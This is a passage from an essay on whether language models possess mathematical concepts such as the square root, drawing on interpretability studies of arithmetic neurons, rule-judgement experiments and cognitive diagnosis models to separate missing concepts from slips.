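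The second obstacle is a limit on computation. A model performs a fixed sequence of operations for each token, and theoretical work shows that models of the usual design cannot solve many step-by-step problems in one pass. Suppose x satisfies x² + 7x + 12 = 0 and the model must simplify √(x²) immediately. It has to find the solutions, −3 and −4, check that both are negative, and then answer −x. If it can write out its working, it can take these steps one at a time.

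Millière and Rathkopf's clearest example is an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it produces a word. The model had to complete a sentence about someone who tried to put glow sticks in jars but needed larger jars because the ____ were too big. It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more, with nothing else about the model or the question changed. Too little processing would be a much less convincing explanation for a mistake on √((−5)²), which takes only two short steps.

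In *mechanistic interference*, a model has learned a method that works, but another process disrupts it. Researchers have observed this in small models trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. Such a model can develop a general method for adding while it still holds memorised answers from earlier in training. These answers cause errors on new sums until further training removes them. A language model might have a mechanism that correctly simplifies √(x²) to |x|, but also a habit of cancelling the square and the root, learned from textbooks whose variables are never negative. It would then write x whenever the habit overrode the mechanism.

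Of the three, interference best fits the error √(x²) = x, because it predicts mistakes only where the habit and the definition give different answers. But a stable misconception would produce the same mistakes, so claiming interference requires separate evidence that the working mechanism exists. Millière and Rathkopf say the most direct way to get that evidence is to look inside the model.

### Why outcomes alone do not settle the matter

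Yetman makes a more general argument using the example of a driver called Maha, who is on her usual route home when her partner rings and asks her to fetch the children from school. She has never driven to the school from there. Whether she comes home with the children does not show whether she had a map, on her phone or in her head. She could have reached the school without one by trying every road in turn, or by following a habit of turning right that happens to lead there. She could also have had a perfect map and failed because every road was closed.

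A model that deletes any minus sign it sees under a root would correctly simplify √((−5)²) to 5 and get every similar exercise right. But given √(x²) and told that x is negative, it would find no minus sign to delete and answer x instead of −x. Varied tests can therefore rule out particular explanations, even if they never leave only one. Yetman accepts that behaviour can make some explanations very implausible. A model trained on records of the board game Othello still made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time when a quarter of the possible games had been left out of its training, which is hard to explain by memory alone.

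Millière and Rathkopf warn against denying a model competence just because it reaches its answers differently from people. They judge a method by how general it is. A model could compute √(x²) by trying numbers until it found a non-negative one whose square is x². Few people would do it that way, but the method follows the definition exactly. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) conclude that performance is at best defeasible evidence of competence, meaning that other evidence can overturn it. They recommend combining controlled experiments with studies of the internal mechanisms that cause a model's answers.

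### A study of rule application

*Evidence of concept mastery in large language models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) reports signs from controlled experiments that models have mastered the concept of a rule, which is not a mathematical concept. The paper first appeared in March 2025 and by August 2026 covered five experiments on 13 models. The experiments use short stories about everyday rules. In one story, a rule forbids shoes in an apartment to keep the floor clean. Someone who walks in wearing dirty boots breaks both the wording and the purpose of the rule. Someone in brand-new shoes breaks only the wording, and someone with filthy bare feet breaks only the purpose. People and models rated how far they agreed that the person had broken the rule.

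The original stories were online, so a model might have memorised people's reactions to them. The researchers therefore wrote matching stories after the models' training data had ended, and gave either the old or the new stories to 115 people and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Wording and purpose both affected every model's ratings in both sets. People gave slightly less weight to wording in the new stories, where its effect was 2.78 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.08 in the old ones. All four models shifted in the same direction. This is the most persuasive result in the study, because the researchers had expected the two sets to be equivalent and the models could not have memorised a difference that was not yet known. Four newer and mostly smaller models showed the same general pattern when the researchers changed the instructions and reversed the scale.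 The median correlation between their average ratings and people's was about 0.91.

The results for time pressure were less clear. People rely more on a rule's purpose when they have to answer within 4 seconds, and more on its wording when they have to wait 15 seconds before answering. The researchers added reminders of these limits to the models' instructions. The reminders could not change how long a model had to compute, so a competent model should have ignored them. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 did, but the other two models in that group and all four of the newer ones did not. Nunes and colleagues treat competence as sensitivity to relevant differences and robustness to irrelevant ones, and by that standard these six models fell short. In the models' favour, the effects of the reminders were much less stable than those of wording and purpose. In a final experiment, increasing reasoning effort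 did not change most models' judgements.

These results support the claim that models can pick out the features that matter in cases they have not seen. They are less informative about failures of use, because there is no agreed right answer when a rule's wording conflicts with its purpose. A correlation of 0.91 with average human opinion is also a much looser standard than correctness in mathematics. If a model got √(x²) right for every positive x and wrong for every negative x, its answers might still correlate well with the correct ones on a test of mostly positive numbers.

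### Knowledge that a model did not volunteer

In a text by Plato, Socrates leads an uneducated boy to double the area of a square by building a new square on its diagonal. If the original square has side s, its diagonal has length s√2, so the new square has area 2s², twice the original's s². In a study published in 2025, the education researchers Nadav Marco and Andreas Stylianides gave this problem to ChatGPT-4. According to the University of Cambridge, they expected it to reproduce Socrates' answer because the text is so famous. It used algebra instead, even after they complained that its answer was only an approximation. It produced the geometrical construction when they said they were disappointed that it could not give an "elegant and exact" answer. When they asked about Plato's text directly, its answers showed full knowledge of it.

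ChatGPT-4 could therefore produce the construction even though it hadn't offered it at first. The prompt that brought it out asked for an "elegant and exact" answer but didn't mention diagonals, so the method must have come from the model. The weakness of the example is that using algebra was not a mistake. The side of the doubled square is s√2, which is exact unless written as a decimal, so the model had merely preferred another method.

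ChatGPT-4 made a mistake on the next problem, which was to double the area of a rectangle while keeping its proportions. It answered that no geometrical solution existed because the rectangle's diagonal could not be used. It was right about the diagonal, but a solution exists. If the sides are a and b, the new sides must be a√2 and b√2, which are the diagonals of squares drawn on the old sides. The model had just used such a diagonal to double the square, so it had the necessary fact and failed to use it. It then doubled a triangle correctly, after more prompting. This evidence comes from conversations with one model that is now old, and Marco and Stylianides caution against reading too much into it.

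### Evidence from new mathematics

AI systems solved several well-known open problems in 2026, and it is hard to see how they could have done so without elementary concepts. In July, Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, obtained with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The conjecture, which Fortune (2026) traces to work by Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. It held that the input can always be recovered from the output if the map's Jacobian determinant, the counterpart of a rate of change for several variables, is constant and not zero. Squaring cannot be reversed, because 3 and −3 both go to 9 (which is also why √ needs a convention), but its rate of change, 2x, is not constant. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains that the counterexample has three variables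 and a constant determinant of −2, yet sends several inputs to the same output.

OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős's about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart, and mathematicians outside the company checked the proof. The distance between points a and b on a number line is √((a − b)²), or |a − b|. Anyone who consistently believed that √(x²) = x would therefore have to accept negative distances.

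A long correct proof is impressive because even a low error rate per step makes one unlikely. By a rough calculation, a system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about 1 in 23,000, of getting every step of a 1,000-step proof right. A system that produces such proofs must either make very few elementary errors or have them caught. If it catches its own errors, it presumably has some grasp of the concepts involved, but if an outside checker catches them, the proof's correctness is partly due to the checker.

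A model that can produce a proof may still simplify √(x²) incorrectly in a quick reply. According to Scientific American, the prompt for one successful OpenAI proof included instructions to divide the work among as many as 64 agents running in parallel. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that most of the prompt was there to get the model to put in the necessary effort. This kind of search can make an unreliable process reliable. If each attempt succeeds only 1 time in 20, a single quick answer has a 95 per cent chance of being wrong. With 64 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96 per cent, and a perfect checker would identify it.

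A proof also does not necessarily use the concept in question. A geometer can often work with squared distances without taking square roots. These results make it very unlikely that the strongest systems have no usable concept of a square root, but they provide little evidence about how often those systems misapply it in ordinary use, and less about smaller models.

### Do language models have performance limits?

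Some linguists, including Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2026) in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, doubt that the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models at all. People struggle with "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died", and the difficulty grows with each added clause, as expected if memory is the problem. "John ate apple the", by contrast, is simply ungrammatical. Ziv and colleagues see no reason to think that more time or working memory would change how current models handle such sentences. If the models have no limit that can be relaxed, their failures can only be attributed to the competence itself.

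The objection has some force against a model that answers immediately. Such a model does the same amount of computation whether the user waits one second or ten, which is why the reminders about time should not have mattered in the rule experiments. But a model that reasons before it answers can use extra time to write more tokens, which add to its working memory. Millière and Rathkopf cite work in which allowing more reasoning tokens raised scores on difficult mathematics and science questions. For these models, at least, researchers can relax a limit, and doing so changes the answers. Ziv and colleagues confine their claim to particular features of grammar, and may still be right about those.

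They also point out that a model's probabilities measure how likely a piece of text is, not whether it is correct. For example, "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is a likely error. The same problem arises with √(x²) = x, which is common in textbooks that assume x is non-negative. A model could rate it as probable text and still work out, given room to reason, that it is false when x = −3. Its quick answer would then reflect what people usually write rather than the definition it uses when it reasons.

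### When the excuse runs out

A defender of this view can call every mistake a performance error, on the grounds that the model had to answer too quickly, the question was confusing, or some other mechanism interfered. But if no pattern of wrong answers could count against the claim that the concept is present, the claim would predict nothing.

Firestone describes two cases in which a failure persisted after researchers had removed the obvious obstacles. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, but they might have the capacity for language and lack a suitable vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. In the second case, image-recognition networks had to judge whether two shapes were the same. They had the same two possible answers as people, and the researchers had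 ruled out limited visual acuity as the cause of failure. On one of the problems, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. A more accommodating test might conceivably have produced a different result in either case.

A defender of the model should therefore name the obstacle before the test and predict how the model will perform without it. No one appears to have run such tests on √(x²). If the difficulty is algebra, errors on √(t² − 10t + 25) should largely disappear when the examiner writes the expression as √((t − 5)²). If the difficulty is too little computation, errors should be concentrated in problems with many steps and become rarer when the model writes out its working. If the model habitually cancels the exponent, it should do better on √(x·x), which has no exponent to cancel, than on √(x²). If it has instead learned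 the general rule that the root of a square is the original number, it should do equally badly on both.

The help must not give away the answer. Reminding a model that √(x²) = −x for negative x would remove the error without showing that the model already had the concept. Even "remember that x may be negative" supplies part of what is being tested. A useful control would give the same help to a small model trained only on texts that treat √(x²) as x. If the small model's answers improved just as much, the help would be teaching the rule rather than eliciting existing knowledge of it.

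If the errors persist after these changes, the defender can propose another obstacle, but that proposal needs its own test. Each failed proposal makes it more likely that the concept is missing or mistaken. If the errors disappear, the defender can predict that the model will get nearly all of the next ten questions right under the improved conditions, including the ones about negative numbers.

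## The view that a model has many partial procedures and no single definition

Both explanations so far treat the definition of √ as something a model either has or lacks, but some students fit neither description. A student might have memorised the roots of the perfect squares up to 144, cancel the exponent whenever a square appears under a root sign, and know nothing else about √. This student would reliably get most textbook exercises right, so it seems too harsh to say that they have no concept of a root. But their mistakes would not be slips either, because they have no working definition to misapply.

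A language model may likewise have several procedures for roots, each of which works on some problems, while the definition it recites is separate text that controls none of them. The procedures would give the same answers to common problems but different answers to rarer ones, such as the root of the square of a negative number. The model's answer to a rare problem would then depend on which procedure the question triggers. Anna, the student in Kontorovich's study who wrote √169 = ±13 but gave a single answer for √(10²), seems to have worked this way.

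### Having a concept by degrees

Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, argue that having a concept is not a yes-or-no matter. They are responding to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that people cannot learn new concepts. Fodor reasoned that learning means testing hypotheses, and that nobody can test a hypothesis they cannot express. To learn that "dax" means "small or red", for instance, a learner must already be able to think "small or red".

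Rule and Piantadosi reply in part that an all-or-nothing notion of possessing a concept misses how people gain information about it. They describe *fierljeppen*, a Dutch sport in which contestants leap onto a pole and vault across a canal. Someone who reads that description has a rudimentary concept of the sport, though presumably a poorer one than a competitor has. Rule and Piantadosi therefore propose an account of possession based on information theory. They also argue that concepts have internal structure and may consist of smaller parts, so a person need not acquire a concept all at once.

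A toy example, much simpler than their account, shows how a learner can have only part of the information needed to identify the rule for √. Suppose the learner considers four rules equally likely: √ gives the non-negative root, the non-positive root, both roots, or the non-negative root except that √(x²) is always x. Identifying the right one takes two bits of information. Seeing √9 = 3 rules out the second and third rules, which provides one bit. Seeing √((−5)²) = 5 rules out the fourth and provides the other bit.

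The example assumes that the learner is looking for one rule. A model that uses different rules on different occasions has no single place on such a scale. It might have complete information about √9 and none about √((−5)²).

### Mechanisms that work side by side

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, offer a way to describe such a mixture. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and distinguish three tiers:

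- *Conceptual understanding* connects the different appearances of one thing. A model with this kind of understanding would treat "√9", "the square root of nine" and "9 to the power one half" as the same.
- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects separate concepts into facts. Their example is that Michael Jordan is a basketball player.
- *Principled understanding* connects many facts through a rule. The rule √(x²) = |x| connects √(5²) = 5 with √((−5)²) = 5.

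Beckmann and Queloz's main example of the lowest tier is a pattern of activity inside Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The pattern appeared in response to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and descriptions of it in several languages. When researchers raised the pattern's strength to ten times its usual maximum, the model generated statements that it was the bridge. For the highest tier, Beckmann and Queloz cite small models, such as those trained on clock arithmetic, that switch quite suddenly from memorised answers to a general method and usually become simpler internally as they do so.

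They argue that the higher mechanisms do not replace the lower ones. Memorised text, shallow shortcuts and general rules can coexist in one model, so they recommend asking which mechanism carries out a particular task. In the case of √, a model might have a general mechanism for |x| alongside its shortcuts and make errors when it fails to use that mechanism, or it might have only the shortcuts. Deciding between these possibilities requires evidence about what models compute.

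### How language models do arithmetic

The best evidence comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) tested whether models calculate with a general algorithm, such as column addition, or from memory. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 problems such as 226 − 68, which the models had to answer immediately. To find which components mattered, they replaced each one's output with its output on an unrelated problem and measured how much the answer's probability changed.

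A small share of the models' neurons, such as 200 per layer (about 1.5 per cent) in Llama3-8B, was enough to account for most of their arithmetic. A neuron is a single number that a layer computes. When it is large, the layer adds a fixed pattern to the hidden state, which can raise the scores of certain answers. Each of the neurons used for arithmetic tended to respond to a simple numerical pattern. One became active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range.

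A group of neurons like this one can single out an answer, even though none of them subtracts. Suppose a second neuron favours numbers ending in 8, and a third favours numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two patterns together allow 158, 168 and 178. Only 158 also fits the third, and it is the correct answer to 226 − 68. Nikankin and colleagues called this mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

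The researchers could assign 91 per cent of the most important neurons to recognisable types of pattern. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and generally fell less on other problems. The problems the model got wrong matched more neurons on average than those it got right, although the researchers had expected it to fail on problems that matched too few. On the problems it got wrong, the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. As the researchers acknowledged, people had chosen the types of pattern, so the models may organise the work differently.

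A few months later, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached what looked like the opposite conclusion. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which the models got right 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent of the time. The hidden state for a number a closely followed a formula made of a itself and the pairs

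cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each pair places the number on a circle that takes T steps to go round. The circle with T = 2 separates odd from even numbers, and the circle with T = 10 gives the last digit. The term a stretches the circles along a line into a kind of helix.

A model can add numbers by adding angles on a circle, as on a clock. When T = 10, each unit is 36°, so 8 is at 288° and 5 is at 180°. Their total is 468°, which is one full turn plus 108°, the position of 3, so the last digit of 8 + 5 is 3. The circle with T = 100 puts the sum at 46.8°, which gives its approximate size, and the two circles together identify 13.

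Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J used the helix by replacing the hidden state for a with a point on the fitted curve. At the best layer, this had about 86 per cent of the real hidden state's effect in restoring the correct answer. For multiplication by 1.5, the figure was only about 66 per cent. They suspected that the model combined the two numbers using identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but could not find that calculation inside it. They also said that the clock method might be only one of several that a model uses.

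### What later studies changed

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the two accounts partly describe the same thing. The paper identifies 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Switching them off reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent. The neurons in each group together represent the sum's position on a circle, although a single neuron with period 2, which responds to whether a sum is odd or even, looks like a simple heuristic. A set of pattern detectors can therefore also be a general method, and a list of what each neuron responds to may not reveal it.

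Llama-3.1-8B used the same neurons to work out which month comes six months after August. It added 6 and 8 to get 14, then converted 14 to February. On month questions it answered wrongly, such as twenty months after October, its internal sum was still correct in 63 per cent of tests. The model had a general procedure for adding and a less reliable one for turning the result into a month.

The waves in number representations are nearly universal. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found closely matching ones in eight models from three families. But Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found the periods 2, 5 and 10 even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in training text. They also trained an older type of network that had a stronger period-10 wave than a modern design, yet a linear probe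 could not recover the last digit from its representations. The waves alone are therefore weak evidence that a model can calculate with them. Experiments that change hidden states and observe the effect on the answer provide better evidence.

How language models carry digits in addition is still poorly understood. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, could read from the hidden states of Olmo-3-7B whether a column of a sum received a carry, but intervening inside the model to change the carry produced the predicted answer in at most 12.5 per cent of cases. *Close enough?* (2026) recounts an earlier finding that errors in ten-digit additions tend to be off by one, because noise pushes a carry signal past a digit boundary. Such an error would be a slip in a general method rather than a sign of a missing procedure. Dalton sees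 no consensus on whether models reason abstractly or rely on memory and heuristics, and thinks they probably do both.

### Three procedures for the square root

There seems to be no comparable study of how a model computes a square root, so the following example is hypothetical. Suppose that a model has three procedures:

- *Recall*: work out the number under the root sign and remember its root, as in √9 = 3.
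- *Cancel*: if the expression under the root sign is a square, remove the root and the exponent, so that √(x²) becomes x.
- *Add ±*: give both roots, as when solving x² = 9.

The table shows the answer each would give. A dash means that the procedure does not apply.

| Problem | Correct answer | Recall | Cancel | Add ± |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √9 | 3 | 3 | – | ±3 |
| √(5²) | 5 | 5 | 5 | ±5 |
| √((−5)²) | 5 | 5 | −5 | ±5 |
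| Solve x² = 5² | 5 and −5 | 5 | 5 | 5 and −5 |
| √(x²) for an unknown negative x | −x | – | x | ±x |

At least one procedure gives the correct answer to each of the first four problems, so a model that always used the right procedure would solve all four. It would still get the last problem wrong, because none of the procedures produces −x. The model could therefore score very well on a test that used only numbers but fail on problems with letters.

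The wording of a question could determine which procedure the model uses. "Evaluate" is usually used when the answer is a number, so it might make recall more likely. "Simplify" often comes before expressions with variables, so it might make cancelling more likely. Suppose that with "evaluate" the model recalls 80 per cent of the time, cancels 15 per cent and adds ± 5 per cent, while with "simplify" it recalls 20 per cent of the time, cancels 75 per cent and adds ± 5 per cent. Its accuracy on √((−5)²) would be 80 per cent with "evaluate" and 20 per cent with "simplify". On √(5²), it would score 95 per cent with either word, because recalling and cancelling give the same answer.

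Real models are sensitive to presentation in arithmetic too. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that Llama-3-8B solved 75 per cent of a set of multiplications written in symbols, 97 per cent of them as Python code and 65 per cent as word problems. The model used a core of the same neurons in all three formats, so these differences do not necessarily mean that it has a separate procedure for each. For problems that the model solved in one format but failed in another, the researchers copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt to the failed one. This corrected 80 to 85 per cent of the multiplication errors and more than 97 per cent of the addition and subtraction errors.

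Naganna and colleagues conclude that most failures come from different activity in one shared mechanism. The percentages are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the copied activity came from a run in which the model had solved the same problem, and copying it may simply have transferred the answer. Still, because the neurons overlap, a large effect of wording is not enough to show that a model has separate procedures.

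### Procedures that never disagree

If a model's procedures together gave the correct root in every case, they would arguably amount to the definition and not just an imitation of it. No finite list of memorised roots covers every number, so at least some of the procedures would have to be general. To simplify √(x²), they would have to give x or −x depending on the sign of x, and a model that did this reliably would be implementing the rule √(x²) = |x|.

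A model with many partial procedures and no single definition would probably meet Yetman's conditions for representation, since information about the sign would guide its answers across many problems. This would hold even if the computation were spread over many neurons, as addition is in Llama-3.1-8B. Beckmann and Queloz's principled understanding also requires a compact mechanism that connects the facts. A large set of special cases could produce the right answers without such a mechanism.

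Changing a convention could help test whether a model's procedures depend on one definition or are independent. An examiner might tell the model that √ denotes the non-positive root for the rest of the conversation. If the procedures depend on one definition, the model should write √9 = −3 and √(x²) = −|x|, and should still give both solutions of x² = 5². If they are independent, it might change its answer to √9 but simplify √(x²) as before. Success on all three would be good evidence of a common definition. Failure would be ambiguous, because the usual convention could interfere with the new one even if the model had a single definition.

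### Whether people are different

Beckmann and Queloz think that models differ from people by using such varied mechanisms in parallel. This contrast is doubtful for square roots, since Anna and the trainee teacher Jan both changed their rule from one question to the next, and Tall and Vinner's concept image comes close to describing partial procedures. Outside algebra, most adults also use different methods for different problems, such as remembering 7 × 8, estimating a restaurant bill and using columns for a long sum.

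People may differ from models more in how they handle conflicting answers. Someone who gets 5 by one method and −5 by another can notice the contradiction and work out which is wrong. A model that writes out its reasoning could do the same, but most of the arithmetic experiments required an immediate answer, which prevented this. The experiments also tested only models, so they cannot show how much people and models differ.

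### Predictions of its own

If a model relies on partial procedures, its errors should cluster where the procedures disagree and match the answer given by whichever one prevails. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in a simpler task in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*. They asked seven models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The correct method is to convert both to the same unit. One shortcut compares only the numbers, which favours 110 cm, and another compares only the units, which favours 1.2 m.

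The models made most of their errors when the two quantities were close. An imprecise version of the correct method would also have trouble there, so the researchers tested what best predicted a model's preferences on new examples. They report detailed results for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. When the lengths were within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the true difference between them explained only 2 per cent of the variation in the model's preferences. The shortcuts, which consider only which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76 per cent, so the errors were far from random.

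The equivalent test for roots would vary the wording of the problems √(5²) and √((−5)²). If the model relies on the three procedures, replacing "evaluate" with "simplify" should have a large effect on its answers to the second problem and little effect on the first. If it instead applies the single rule √(x²) = x, it should get the second problem wrong with either word. If its errors are only occasional slips, they should be rare on both problems.

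Interference, in which a habit overrides a working definition, is harder to rule out because it also predicts errors where the two conflict. It would help to use a problem that none of the three procedures can solve, such as asking for x in terms of √n when x is negative and x² = n. The definition gives x = −√n, whereas cancelling gives √n and the remaining procedure gives ±√n. A model with a working definition should answer correctly at least some of the time, and one with only the three procedures should not.

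If the model did find it, a defender of partial procedures could always propose a fourth procedure. To test the view fairly, researchers would have to infer the procedures from one set of questions and use them to predict the errors on another. Sasaki and colleagues similarly tested their shortcuts on examples they had not used to fit their predictions.

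## Separating a missing concept from slips by repeated questions

Every explanation so far can account for a model writing √((−5)²) = −5 once. The explanations differ in what they predict for the next twenty questions, so an examiner needs a way to weigh many answers together. Teachers face the same problem with a student who gets 15 out of 20 questions right, and specialists in educational testing have developed statistical models to address it.

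### Slips and lucky guesses

One of the most common cognitive diagnosis models is the DINA model, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". *Mechanics Cognitive Diagnostic* (2026) uses it to work out which parts of introductory physics a student has mastered. The model assumes that each question requires certain skills, and that a student either has a skill or lacks it. A student with all the required skills answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip. A student who lacks one or more of them answers correctly only by luck, with probability g. According to *Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (2022), which traces the model to a 2001 paper by Junker and Sijtsma, researchers usually require 1 − s to be greater than g. This means that students with all the required skills are more likely to answer correctly than students who lack any of them.

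To keep skills such as factorising out of the test, suppose that an examiner asks n questions that depend only on the definition of √, all with the same s and g. A system with the concept produces a particular sequence of k right and n − k wrong answers with probability (1 − s)ᵏ sⁿ⁻ᵏ. A system without it produces the same sequence with probability gᵏ (1 − g)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the answers favour the concept:

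LR = [(1 − s)/g]ᵏ × [s/(1 − g)]ⁿ⁻ᵏ

For yes-or-no questions, g is 0.5. If s is 0.1, each right answer multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. With 15 right answers out of 20, the ratio is 1.8¹⁵ × 0.2⁵, or about 2 to 1 in favour of the model having the concept. Changing one answer from wrong to right multiplies the ratio by 9, so 18 right answers give about 1,600 to 1 in favour, and 14 give about 4 to 1 against.

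A system with the concept would get exactly 15 right about 3 per cent of the time, and one without it about 1.5 per cent. Because both are unlikely, an examiner who sees this score should suspect that neither description fits.

The result also depends heavily on the slip rate, s. If something about the test raises s to 0.4, 18 correct answers out of 20 favour the concept by only about 17 to 1. If the examiner knows neither s nor g, the score cannot show whether the system has the concept. A system that is right 75 per cent of the time could have the concept and slip on a quarter of the questions, or lack it and guess correctly on three quarters.

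Testing specialists address this problem by estimating the slip rate s and the guessing rate g from many people's answers to many questions. In *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and Gu (2026) did the same with 2,765 language models and 903 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, which they sorted into 28 skills. The average guessing rate was 0.15. The paper also reports an average of 0.53 for a parameter that is described in the text as the slip rate but defined in the formula as the chance of success. On either reading, models that supposedly had the required skills failed about half the time.

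With a slip rate that high, a wrong answer is weak evidence and multiplies the ratio by only about 0.6. But the problems were hard, the skills were broad (such as "Nonlinear Root and Complex Numbers"), and many of the failures may have come from skills missing from the list of 28. A model that knows the definition of √ should slip much less often on √((−5)²).

### A wrong rule with a good score

The DINA model allows for a missing concept but not for a wrong one. If a language model has learned the false rule that √(x²) = x for every real x, its score depends only on the share of questions with a negative x. With a negative x in half the questions, the language model scores 50 per cent, which is also the expected score from guessing by coin flip.

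Suppose that 15 of the 20 questions involve a positive x and five a negative x, and that two models both score 15:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right when x is positive | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Right when x is negative | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Total right | 15 | 15 |

To compare the misconception with the correct concept, suppose that a system with either one departs from its rule on one question in ten. Both rules give the same answer for positive x, so those 15 questions don't affect the comparison. Each wrong answer for a negative x favours the misconception by 0.9/0.1 = 9 to 1, and each right answer favours the concept by the same factor. Model A's answers therefore favour the misconception by 9⁵, or about 59,000 to 1, while Model B's favour the concept by 9³, or 729 to 1, a difference that the total score does not show.

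Teachers have long mistaken regular errors for random ones. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, describe a pupil whose teacher thought for much of a school year that his arithmetic was erratic. Given a word problem that required 2,975 + 1,828, the pupil answered 3,191 instead of 4,803. Whenever a column came to ten or more, he wrote down the 1 he should have carried and dropped the other digit. From right to left, the columns here come to 13, 9, 17 and 3, so he wrote 1, 9, 1 and 3. The teacher saw only the final answer and concluded that the pupil also had trouble with word problems.

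Finding the rule requires questions on which it gives a wrong answer. In their collection of student misconceptions, Chen and colleagues restricted the numbers in each question so that the misconception always affects the result. For √(x²) = x, the question must use a negative x or ask about all real numbers. In The Math Doctors' *Squares, Roots, and Negative Numbers*, a single question exposed the rule without mentioning negative numbers. A high-school student who wrote in had been asked for the range of x + √(x²). He simplified the expression to 2x and concluded that it could take any real value. In fact, it is 2x for x ≥ 0 but 0 for every negative x, so it is never negative.

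Two wrong rules can also produce the same wrong answer. *Probe Before You Preach* (Xu and Yu, 2026) gives the example of a student who writes (−2)² = −4. The student may have read the expression as −(2²), multiplied −2 by the exponent, or known the rule and slipped. If two of these explanations are equally likely, anyone who picks one from that answer alone will be wrong at least half the time, however long they reason. A second question can help, but only if the examiner chooses it carefully. On (−2)³, the first wrong rule gives the correct answer, −8. On (−3)², the correct rule gives 9 and the two wrong rules give −9 and −6, so the answer distinguishes all three.

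The same problem arises with √((−5)²) = −5. The model may have cancelled the square against the root, or it may treat √ as the negative root. Asking for √(5²) would separate these explanations, because cancelling gives 5 and taking the negative root gives −5.

### Why asking again adds little

Twenty answers to one question give far less evidence about whether a language model has a concept than answers to twenty different questions. The formula for the likelihood ratio assumes that answers are independent once we know whether the system has the concept. *Theory of self-learning Q-matrix* (2010) states this assumption explicitly for the DINA model. Repeated samples violate it because, although each run is an independent draw, all the runs share whatever is peculiar to that prompt. If the language model has memorised √((−5)²) = 5 from a textbook, it will be right in every run, and the examiner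 will learn nothing about √((−7)²).

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured the effect. They asked seven models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, to judge whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer, and sampled each judgement ten times. If ρ is the correlation between two judgements of the same item, N samples are worth

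N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. On their main set of questions, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten samples were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent judgements. More samples hardly help, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ. For Qwen3-32B, ten samples were worth 1.34 independent judgements and twenty would be worth 1.37.

Suppose that a model answers √((−5)²) correctly in all of 20 runs. If the answers are independent, they favour the concept by 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000 to 1. If ρ is 0.7, the 20 answers are worth only about 1.4 independent ones, and the ratio falls to about 2 to 1. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which discusses safety tests, warns that putting the reduced number into a likelihood formula, as done here, is only a first approximation.

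The same paper notes that different questions from one template are also correlated, though usually less strongly. With ten questions per template and a correlation of 0.1, the formula implies that 100 questions are about as informative as 53 independent ones. An examiner therefore learns more from many kinds of question than from many values of x in the same template. Repeating a prompt is still useful for the narrower purpose of measuring how much a model's answers to it vary.

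### Two versions of one question

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, published in October, propose a method that combines correctness with consistency. They start with a rule, generate problems of increasing size that all depend on it, and write each problem in two versions that must have the same answer. To meet their standard of competence, a model must answer both versions correctly throughout the family of problems. Each pair of answers falls into one of three groups, whose shares add up to 1:

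- **R**: both answers are right.
- **D**: both are wrong.
- **U**: exactly one is right.

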